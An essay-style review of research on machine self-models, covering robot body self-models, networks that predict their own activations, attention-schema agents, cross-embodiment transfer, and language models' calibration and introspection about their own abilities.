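Later robots have learned self-models from ordinary cameras. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) gave a twelve-joint walking robot a forward-facing camera. The self-model used five recent images and a proposed motor command to predict how the robot's position and orientation would change. Before each move, the robot compared the predictions for about a hundred commands. It outscored two conventional ways of generating a gait, although the real-world averages come from only three trials. Hu and colleagues repeat the claim that self-models become more valuable as robots become more complex, but they cite earlier work for it.

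In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used images from one external camera to train a self-model of a robot arm with four joints. The model learned which points in space the arm would occupy at any combination of joint angles, and the arm could use it to follow a spiral path and plan its way around obstacles. After the researchers replaced one link with a bent one and retrained the model on new images, its predictions matched the damaged arm. The self-model also predicted images of the arm better than two simple methods, one of which reused the stored image with the most similar joint angles. This comparison tested the model's accuracy, but not whether an arm without a self-model could have done the same tasks.

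Two other 2025 papers examined whether such methods work outside the laboratory. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred and noisy images made visual self-models less accurate and worsened the robots' planning and damage recovery. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background restored nearly all of the performance. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses a motion sensor instead of cameras to identify missing or faulty limbs while the robot walks, including on sand, slopes and rocks.

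The blurred images are a rough substitute for the missing comparison, because they show that worse self-models lead to worse behaviour. But engineers designed these robots to plan with their self-models, so some loss of performance was inevitable. Finding self-models in robots that nobody had designed to have them would be more informative. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) reports signs of this in robots that learn several tasks in turn.

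### Networks that predict their own activity

Other experiments test self-models of internal states instead of bodies. Each artificial neuron in a neural network produces a number, called an activation, in response to an input. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict some of their own activations while learning an ordinary classification task.

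Training a network means adjusting its weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce an error score called the loss. Premakumar and colleagues added together two kinds of error:

*L* = *vC* + (*w*/*n*) Σ(*â* − *a*)².

Here *C* is the classification error, *a* is an activation, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and *n* is the number of activations to predict. The numbers *v* and *w* set how much classification and self-modelling count towards the loss. Suppose a network has two activations, 3 and 1, and predicts 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. If *w* is 10, self-modelling adds 5 to the loss.

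The networks had to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), sort small colour photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), or judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB). The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and compared the results with those of networks that only had to classify. They measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters the network effectively uses. Weights close to zero have little effect, so a network with many of them has fewer connections that matter. The researchers removed the self-modelling outputs before measuring so that the networks they compared had the same structure.

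Both measures were generally lower in the self-modelling networks on all three tasks, and in most cases they fell further as self-modelling became more important in the loss. Premakumar and colleagues explain that the activations and the predictions of them both depend on the weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Similarly, a household robot could forecast its day better by learning more about its habits or by adopting a fixed routine.

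Self-modelling made the networks simpler, but it didn't improve their accuracy on the digits or the photographs, and improved it only slightly on the reviews. The two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 neurons in their hidden layer, failed to learn the digits properly when *w* was 20 or 50. Premakumar and colleagues think that self-modelling interfered with the main task.

This result counts against the idea that self-modelling automatically raises capability. It may also complicate the claim that the two grow together, because a system under pressure to predict itself may become simpler instead of developing a richer self-model.

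The self-modelling in this experiment was very basic. In the digit and review networks, the final layer had to predict the same activations that it received as input, so it could have succeeded by copying them. Copying activations is much simpler than forecasting one's own future actions. The experiment also compared self-modelling networks only with networks that had no additional task. A useful control would be a network that predicts the activations of another, fixed network. If the control became just as simple as the self-modelling networks, the effect would come from the extra task and not from self-modelling.

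### Agents that model their own attention

In neural networks, attention is a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more influence than others. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, the attention schema. The theory also predicts that modelling one's own attention makes it easier to understand other people's.

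In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested this with teams of simulated agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. They compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to a second network. Agents did best when the second network predicted their attention and could also switch parts of it off. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal", though later papers sometimes cite it as a large gain.

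*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) separated the possible benefits more carefully. One network, the sender, classified images while the researchers recorded its attention, and they scrambled half of the recordings. Another network, the receiver, learned to tell the genuine recordings from the scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

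When both networks had an attention schema, the receiver was right 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent when neither had one. Accuracy was 70.6 per cent when only the sender had a schema and 54.6 per cent when only the receiver did. So the schema did more to make a network easy to interpret than to help it interpret others. This fits the finding that self-modelling makes networks simpler, though Graziano is an author of both studies.

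The result may have another explanation. The schema networks could switch off parts of their attention, which left a sparser pattern with many zeros. Scrambling may be easier to detect in such a pattern, whether or not the network can predict its own attention. Testing a sender with the same on-off switches but no training in self-prediction would show which feature matters.

Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in an image together. Each pair earned reward for colouring new pixels and lost some when both networks chose the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels while its partner coloured few, which suggests the partner had become easier to predict.

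The benefit did not extend to networks working alone. Networks with and without a schema were about equally accurate at classifying images and at learning a second classification task after the first. These comparisons showed no sign of a general gain in ability, but they had little statistical power and could have missed a modest improvement.

Attention schemas can also help an agent that isn't cooperating with others. In the original single-agent experiment, reported in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021), an agent had to follow a falling ball across a noisy screen and catch it with a paddle. The agent could move a small window that removed the noise inside it. A built-in schema recorded the window's position, and the agent learned poorly without that schema.

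Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, reproduced this result without building the schema in. They gave the agent a spare display containing a black square it could move freely. At the original noise level, the trained agent scored 3.74 out of a possible 4 for following the ball and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. An agent that trained for about as long without the display scored −0.39 and −0.84 (failures lost points). The first agent had learned to move the square in a way that carried information about its attention window. A separate network could locate the window 60 per cent of the time from the screen alone, and 81 per cent when it also had the square.

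The display helped most at intermediate noise levels. When the screen outside the window was completely black, for example, the window was obvious and the agent had little need for a record of it. This suggests that a self-model is useful when a system's own state affects what it should do and the system can't easily observe that state. But the experiment used only one agent per noise level, and the researchers had removed the memory that the original agent used. The spare display may therefore have helped by giving the agent a place to store information, which an agent with ordinary memory would already have.

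The square also gave only hints about the window's position, yet this agent did about as well as one with a built-in exact copy. Completing the self-model brought no measurable improvement in this case, which matters for the argument that self-knowledge limits intelligence.

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, report benefits beyond cooperation: more accurate classification of images and text, faster learning, and better performance on noisy data. Their module compresses a network's pattern of attention into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the pattern from them, and adds the result to the original. These findings seem to conflict with the null result of Farrell and colleagues, though the two designs are quite different. Compression can filter out noise and the module adds parameters, so better accuracy alone doesn't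 show that modelling attention helped. The study also isn't a fully independent confirmation, because Dianbo Liu, the first author of the 2023 study, is one of its authors.

### From robots to evolution

Kwiatkowski and colleagues extend their robot result to animals. They suggest that simple organisms can manage with a single model of how to behave because they perform few tasks in few environments. Complex organisms would learn faster by separating a model of themselves from a model of everything else, and this advantage may have contributed to the origin of human self-awareness. The proposal is reasonable, but it goes far beyond the evidence, since the robots' self-models predicted only sensor readings.

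Research on people offers some correlational support for a link between intelligence and self-knowledge. In Ohtani and Hisasaka's 2018 meta-analysis of metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), people with better metacognition tended to score higher on intelligence tests, but the relationship was far from perfect. Metacognition also helped to predict academic performance even after allowing for intelligence. Metacognition and intelligence therefore rise together to some extent but are distinct, and something else, such as education, may improve both. The correlation can't test the claim about complex bodies, because people's bodies have the same number of joints whatever their scores.

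Comparisons between species are also inconclusive. Hu and colleagues say that only a few species, such as humans, chimpanzees and orangutans, can recognise themselves in a mirror. But in 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, scraped their throats after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror. Critics replied that the mark looked like a parasite, so the scraping might not show self-awareness. If the fish do recognise themselves, this ability doesn't require a large brain or high general intelligence. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes similar evidence from a humanoid robot that can pick out its own body from several others by combining vision with its sense of how its joints are moving. Recognising one's reflection is also different from predicting one's movements, which is what the robot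 experiments measured. To test the evolutionary claim, biologists would need to compare related species with simpler and more complex bodies and measure how well each predicts the results of its own movements.

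## Evidence from transfer learning and multi-task systems

A household robot handles different objects when it cooks, folds sheets and carries laundry, but it uses the same arm for all three. This suggests that training one machine on many tasks should reward self-modelling, because the machine stays the same and can reuse what it learns about itself. This would be a case of transfer, where learning one task makes another easier to learn.

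A policy that controls many different bodies has to either receive a description of its current body or infer which one it has.

### Why sharing pays

Rich Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) is the classic demonstration that learning related tasks together can help. He trained neural networks with one shared layer and a separate output for each task. In one experiment, a network learned to steer from simulated images of a road. It steered better when it was also trained to report features such as the positions of the road's edges and centre line. Steering depends on these features, but a network trained only to steer has to learn them from its steering errors.

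Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) supplies the mathematics. If one representation serves every task, the tasks can split the cost of learning it. In simplified form, the number of examples per task is

*a* + *b*/*n*,

where *b* is the cost of learning the shared representation, *a* is the extra cost of each task, and *n* is the number of tasks.

Suppose learning a shared representation takes 10,000 examples and each task takes 100 more. One task alone then needs 10,100 examples. A hundred tasks need 20,000 in total, or 200 each, compared with 1,010,000 if they are learned separately. With a thousand tasks the number falls to 110 each, and it can never fall below 100. Most of the saving per task therefore comes within the first hundred tasks. Because the representation takes the same 10,000 examples however many tasks it serves, the calculation gives a reason to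 have one but no reason for it to keep growing.

The calculation is the same whether the representation describes the system itself or its surroundings. In Caruana's driving experiment, the extra tasks were about the road, not the vehicle. A kitchen robot's tasks have its arm in common, but also the cupboards, the worktop and gravity.

A separate self-model is useful only if the surroundings change while the body stays the same. Suppose a robot needed 10,000 examples, 2,000 to learn about its body and 8,000 to learn about its owner's kitchen. If the owner moves house and the robot can keep its self-model and relearn only the kitchen, it needs 8,000 new examples instead of 10,000. The fraction saved, here a fifth, would be smaller if the body were simpler or the new kitchen were harder to learn.

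### What stays the same when the task changes

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues base their search for a robot "self" on the claim that the agent is the only thing common to every task. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and repeated the cycle fifty times. Each stage started with the network from the stage before. For comparison, they trained other networks on a single behaviour for the same number of stages.

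The researchers grouped neurons with similar activity and tracked the groups from one stage to the next. They called the largest group the self. When the task changed, this group changed by about 17 percentage points less than the other neurons. In networks trained only to walk, the largest group was much smaller and its stability was closer to that of the other neurons. Networks controlling a six-legged robot and a robot arm also developed a large, stable group when their tasks changed.

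However, the legged robots always moved on the same flat floor, with the same friction and gravity, so the stable neurons might represent the floor as much as the body. The arm is better evidence because it used different objects in different tasks. A clearer test would vary the floor and the body separately and check which change disturbs the stable group. It would also help to know whether the group's activity encodes any particular fact about the body, such as the length of a leg, which Jhunjhunwala and colleagues don't report testing.

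The researchers tested whether the stable group matters when the robot learns a new behaviour. Freezing the connections into the group led to better performance than freezing the same number of other neurons, but only by a median of 1.6 per cent. Resetting neurons in the group did more damage than resetting others, by a median of 0.6 per cent. When the researchers resampled their data, the differences kept the predicted direction just over 90 per cent of the time, and a second, rank-based analysis gave more than 99 per cent.

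The stable group therefore probably matters a little more than the other neurons. If it held the robot's only model of its body, resetting it would probably have done much more damage. But the networks kept training after the reset, so they may have rebuilt what they lost.

### Recombining robots and tasks

Engineers can also build the separation into a system and test whether the parts are reusable. *Policy Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divided each policy into two modules. The task module receives information such as where the object is and where it should go. The robot module receives the task module's output and the robot's joint angles, and chooses the movement.

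Before a test on a real arm, one policy had learned in simulation to push a cylinder with the arm fully working, and another had learned to push a cube with one of the arm's joints locked. The researchers joined the first policy's robot module to the second policy's task module. The combined policy then had to push a cube with the fully working arm, which neither original policy had done.

Directly joining two separately trained modules tends to fail because they can encode the same situation in different ways. This happened even when two networks had learned the same task on the same robot. Jian and colleagues solved the problem by encoding each situation as its similarity to 128 reference situations. Modules that share the same reference situations can use each other's encodings.

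The table gives success rates on the real arm, each from twenty trials. The undivided policy was an ordinary network that the researchers cut in half and recombined in the same way.

| Policy | Before any further training | After more training in simulation | After five more hours on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules with shared landmarks | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Two modules without them | 0% | 50% | 60% |
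| Undivided policy | 0% | 45% | 55% |

Shared landmarks made a large difference, but a separate robot module made almost none. In the last column, the two policies without landmarks differ by a single trial out of twenty. The landmarks describe the task, so most of the improvement came from a better way to pass on task information, not from a better model of the robot.

The method also did much worse on harder combinations. In simulation, with no further training, it succeeded 16 to 27 per cent of the time on the three combinations closest to what the modules had already learned. On the other five, it and all the alternatives succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

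Jian and colleagues acknowledge that their modules don't completely separate information about the robot from information about the task, because the two modules learned together. The engineers also imposed the division themselves. Their result shows that a machine can reuse knowledge tied to its body, but not that broad training would lead it to separate that knowledge on its own.

### When only the arm carries over

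If self-knowledge is what makes learning transferable, it should help most when an agent with a familiar body encounters unfamiliar objects. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) includes a test of this kind. The study compared model-based agents, which plan by predicting the results of their actions, with model-free agents, which learn the value of actions directly. The agents first explored without any task, earning reward for reaching situations that were new to them, and then learned specific tasks.

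The first setting was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off threats. Human experts score about 50. An agent that used a model both to explore and to learn the tasks scored 16.4, and one that used a model for neither scored 6.7. A model-based agent that skipped exploration scored 4.4. An agent that explored with a model but learned the tasks without one scored only 8.8, which suggests that some of the useful knowledge was in the model. The agents also benefited from keeping the habits of action they had learned while exploring.

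In RoboDesk, a simulated arm works at a desk with the same objects throughout. Exploring with a model helped the agent learn the tasks faster, but it ended up performing no better than an agent that started from scratch.

The third setting, Meta-World, is the closest to the argument from transfer. The arm stayed the same, but the final tasks included objects the agent had never seen. The model-based agent had only a small advantage over an agent that started from scratch, and the advantage lasted for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. The agents that had explored without a model did worse than if they had never explored. This is negative transfer, where earlier learning makes later learning harder.

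Walker and colleagues speculate that only knowledge of the arm's movements carried over, and that this may not be enough. This would explain why the result differed from that of the simulated robot that reused its self-model to go from walking to jumping. That robot had little to learn about except its own body, while the arm in Meta-World also had to learn how new objects behave.

Meta-World doesn't settle whether a separate self-model would help. The agents saw only camera images, and their models had no separate parts for the arm and the objects. What they had learned about the old objects may have interfered with learning about the new ones. An agent that could keep its model of the arm and discard the rest might have done better.

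### One policy for many bodies

In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. For robots with little data of their own, a policy trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often than individual laboratories' existing methods. For robots with plenty of data, the same policy did worse than one trained on that robot's data alone. A larger network trained on the pool did not have this problem, so the smaller one probably lacked the capacity to learn to control so many robots well.

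Twenty-two robots are too few to show how performance on new bodies depends on the number of bodies in training. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used 1,012 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots that differed in size, leg proportions, number of knees and range of movement. The researchers trained an expert policy for each body, then trained one general policy to imitate the experts. They held a fifth of the bodies out of this training for testing.

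Training on more bodies improved the general policy's performance on bodies it had never controlled. Its average reward on these unseen bodies rose from 18 when it trained on 5 per cent of the available bodies to nearly 30 when it trained on all of them. More data from the same few bodies was a poor substitute. With only 5 per cent of the bodies, performance barely improved once the amount of data had been quadrupled.

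The benefit levelled off at about a hundred bodies for quadrupeds and six-legged robots, but it kept growing for humanoids, which are less stable and harder to control. The policy also worked on two real robots without further training, though less well on the humanoid than on the quadruped. The quadruped walked with a steady limp when the researchers restricted the movement of one knee.

The researchers gave this policy a description of every joint and motor, so it didn't have to discover what body it had. In *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) ask how much of this information engineers should supply and how much a policy could infer by moving and observing the result. They point out that two robots can look alike but respond differently to the same command, so a camera may not provide enough information. For example, a household robot with a worn shoulder motor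 might look new and detect the wear only when it lifts a heavy pan.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, measured how much a description of a robot's body helps a policy control it. They generated about a million simulated robot arms and trained a policy on successful movements from roughly 800,000 of them. The policy received camera images, an instruction, and a description of where each joint was, how it could move and what it was connected to. It succeeded 63 per cent of the time on arms and scenes it had never encountered.

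Without the description, success fell by 5.1 percentage points. Halving the number of training bodies lowered success by 6.5 points, and using only an eighth of them lowered it by 26.8. So for arms similar to those in training, the description helped a little less than doubling the number of bodies did. Fan and colleagues explain that the policy could partly infer its body from the camera images and joint readings.

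The description mattered far more for an unusual body. One real arm had a shorter reach than about 99 per cent of the generated arms and a gripper the policy had never seen. On this arm, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the description, and a version without it failed in all 20. On a more typical real arm, the two versions succeeded in 14 and 11 trials, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap on the unusual arm is much too large to be chance, but one arm can't show how common such cases are.

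The two arms illustrate why, as Ai and colleagues argue, calling a robot "unseen" means little unless researchers also report how it differs from the robots in training. Both real arms were new to the policy, but a body description was essential for only one of them.

Training on so many bodies didn't make the policy better at everything. In simulation, it performed best overall of five policies on a standard arm, although it was the only one not trained on that arm. But it succeeded in closing things, such as drawers, only 53 per cent of the time, while two of the others managed more than 70 per cent. This gap may be due to differences in the policies' other training data rather than negative transfer.

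Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on three kinds of task with the unfamiliar arms. It succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for their own policy on the same kinds of task. With twice as many steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 55 per cent, and the researchers noticed that it kept trying different solutions after it failed. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for some of the information a system lacks about its body, at least if failures do little damage.

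### Whether self-models form without being built in

Gato performed hundreds of tasks without a component designed as a self-model. This is evidence that broad competence doesn't require a self-model, but only if none formed inside the network during training. Gato must at least have used its inputs to distinguish controlling a game from controlling a robot arm, since the two need different outputs. That is a very limited kind of self-knowledge, and Gato's performance alone can't show whether it had more.

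To find out whether such a policy has a model of its body, researchers would have to look inside it. They could take a policy that receives no description of its body and try to read a property of the body, such as arm length, from the network's activity. If they succeeded, they could remove that information and see whether performance fell more than when they removed a similar amount of other information. Both steps are necessary, because a network can contain information it never uses, and damaging a group of neurons can harm performance whatever the neurons represent.

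Some of the experiments above include parts of this test. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* mapped its policy's internal states and found separate clusters for humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots, with smaller clusters for different numbers of knees. But the policy had received this information as input, so the clusters may show only that it retained the information. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues damaged neurons without establishing what those neurons represented. Fan and colleagues removed the body description from their policy's input, but the policy could still infer its body in other ways.

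Their policy's behaviour is suggestive, though. When an object lay at the edge of a short arm's reach, the policy approached it from the side, but with a longer arm it reached the same distance from above. Ai and colleagues distinguish such changes of strategy from adapting the joints to reproduce the same motion. For example, one robot may unfold a garment by shaking it, while a weaker robot may have to unfold it step by step. To choose between strategies, a policy has to relate the goal to what its body can do. That could involve a model of its abilities as well as its shape, but their policy might instead have learned a direct association between short arms and sideways grasps.

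The idea that a self-model must keep growing has less support. In the four-legged robot, the stable group grew during the early cycles and then levelled off at about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer, which could simply reflect the size of the network. In the robot arm experiments, the group's size varied with the set of tasks, but Jhunjhunwala and colleagues leave the reasons for future work.

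The self-knowledge in these robot experiments is also almost entirely about the robots' own bodies, so the experiments give little support to the idea that a machine must predict its own choices to become more capable.

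## Whether stronger language models know more about themselves

Most language models have no body, but researchers can ask them about their abilities, internal states and situation. The answers are harder to interpret than a robot's movements, because a correct answer may only repeat what people have written about AI systems.

If self-knowledge grows with capability, stronger models should do better on all three kinds of question.

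### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers test a model's knowledge of its own abilities by asking it how likely it is to get each task right and comparing these estimates with the results. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should get about 70 per cent of tasks right when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. A model discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong.

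Overconfidence can shrink as models get better at tasks, even if their self-knowledge stays the same. Suppose two models report 90 per cent confidence on every task, but the first is right 60 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The first is badly overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated, but only because the second is better at the tasks. It has no more self-knowledge than the first, since both models report the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

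The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Both of these models score 0.5, the same as guessing. A third model might give 80 and 60 per cent to two questions it gets right, and 70 and 50 per cent to two it gets wrong. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so this model's AUROC is 0.75.

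Good discrimination doesn't prove self-knowledge either. If an exam mixes simple sums with famous unsolved problems, anyone who can tell them apart can predict almost any candidate's results. A model needs self-knowledge only to predict where its results will differ from everyone else's.

### Forecasting success

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did the best-known early work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They measured the probability a model assigned to its own answer being true, and also trained models to estimate in advance whether they knew an answer. Larger models were reasonably well calibrated when the questions were in the right format. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), this work helped establish calibration as a common way to study a model's self-knowledge.

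Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend, although several of them discriminated better than most of the Claude models.

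Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in this test, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. They avoided this problem in another experiment by using longer software tasks and asking for a new forecast after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

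*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on much harder problems. The researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine. Proof-checking software verified the solutions, although some of the checks took certain geometric facts as given.

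| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high, but they still helped to rank the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. The forecasts' AUROC was 0.714, but that figure is very uncertain with only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.91. The model also solved some of the conjectures with the same argument, so they weren't independent tests.

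Selecting the problems with the highest forecasts probably made the model look more overconfident than it would on a random sample. If its forecasts were partly noise, many of the selected problems would be ones it had overrated. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 54 and nine. A system can evidently settle open conjectures while greatly misjudging how many it can settle, which is evidence against the claim that high capability requires accurate knowledge of one's own abilities.

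This study covered only one model, so it can't show a trend. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks. The frontier model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, they overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but their success rates fell further. This looks like self-knowledge growing with capability, but it could be the same effect as in the example of the two models that always give 90 per cent.

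Newer models sometimes err by underrating themselves. In a test from *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their scores on a programming benchmark without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates bore little relation to how well they did on each task. The newer Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86 per cent on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 5 gave its estimates in a separate step.

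The broadest evidence on the trend comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and had them rate their confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on 26 simulated customer-service tasks, but on 165 research tasks that involved web browsing and handling files, it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the latest models. Even on the customer-service tasks, most models' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, by a modest margin.

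Rabanser and colleagues also found that errors in a benchmark can make a model look overconfident. Earlier research had identified mistakes in 24 of the original 50 customer-service tasks. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure, and the model's justified confidence counts as overconfidence. Calibration looked much better once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

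Results are also mixed when models from the same family are compared. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compares two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The larger model was better calibrated and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the researchers also used each model's confidence to rank seven kinds of task by how well the model did them, and the larger model's ranking was less accurate. So a larger model can be better at judging single answers but worse at judging which kinds of task it does well.

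*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured how much larger a model's calibration error was when it forecast its performance on tasks that combine two skills than on tasks that need only one. The extra error was 0.81 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.55 with 70 billion and 0.50 with 405 billion. This suggests that size helps, but the newer Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, had an extra error of 0.80. This version of the test used only about 25 tasks, and the preprint's text and main table give different ranges for some of its other measures, so these numbers need an independent check.

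The wording of the question also matters, because a model's stated confidence may miss information that its other self-ratings would capture. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, understanding, ability and confidence, along with three emotional qualities such as pleasantness. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted mistakes better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the AUROC of the best single rating was higher than that of confidence by about 10 percentage points for proprietary models and 8 for open ones. Effort was the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were the best on recall tasks.

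Other studies may therefore have found low discrimination partly because they didn't ask the right question. But effort ratings are also the most likely to reflect how hard a task is for everybody. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings involve genuine self-monitoring. Small and large models were about equally overoptimistic in their effort ratings, which doesn't suggest that this kind of self-knowledge grows with size.

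### Acting on the forecast

A model of one's own abilities is useful only if it improves decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered each language model nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying one dollar for success and costing one dollar for failure. The model could accept or decline each contract after seeing the results of those it had already accepted. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

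Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet's discrimination did not improve during the series. It earned more because it judged its overall chances better and became more selective, so it took mainly the contracts on which its confidence was already highest. Its existing discrimination made this selectivity profitable in this setting. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

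The models accepted a contract when their stated confidence was above some threshold and declined it otherwise, so their mistakes came mainly from overconfidence.

Wang's results seem to show the opposite. His models could partly identify the subjects they were weak in, but they still attempted tasks in those subjects and got many wrong. Giving them their own test scores made no significant difference. When an outside program enforced limits based on those scores, the rate of confident failures fell from 60 per cent to 14 per cent. Some of that fall is automatic, because his measure doesn't count a task as a failure if the model passes it on.

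The two experiments probably had different results because the models saw different information when they decided. In the contract experiment, the models had to give a probability and a decision in the same reply, and the offer stated the penalty for failure. In Wang's experiment, the models had to recognise for themselves that their scores in a subject were relevant to the next task. A model may therefore have information about its abilities but use it in decisions only when the situation prompts it to.

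### Internal states and dispositions

Introspection requires a report to depend on the internal state it describes, so a forecast of success is not necessarily introspection. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. In an example from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or words.

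Models can seem to have special access to their own states when they don't. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their output is, and a model can sometimes report correctly whether its temperature is high or low. But Siyuan Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can infer this from how erratic its text looks, as any other reader could.

A system can represent what it knows without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case study of how a language model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The model used circuits that represent the limits of its knowledge, without examining its own activity. A librarian can similarly know that the library has no books in Finnish without checking the shelves.

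*Looking Inward* (Felix Binder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model has privileged access to facts about itself, meaning access that an outside observer lacks. The researchers trained one model to predict facts about its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on the first one's actual responses to make the same predictions. The first model was more accurate, and it still predicted itself well when the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. If outside information were enough, the second model should have done about as well.

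The model's advantage over an observer in predicting its own behaviour appeared only on simple tasks that didn't differ too much from the training examples. This advantage could also arise without a separate self-model. To predict how it would answer a question, a model can begin working out the answer and report what it gets. Because the same network makes the prediction and produces the answer, the two will tend to match.

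This advantage may not extend to general habits. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training made models from four families better at predicting their response to a particular prompt, but it didn't improve their knowledge of how they tend to behave across situations, such as how readily they flatter users. The two abilities seem to be separate, so a high score for self-prediction doesn't show that a model knows its general habits.

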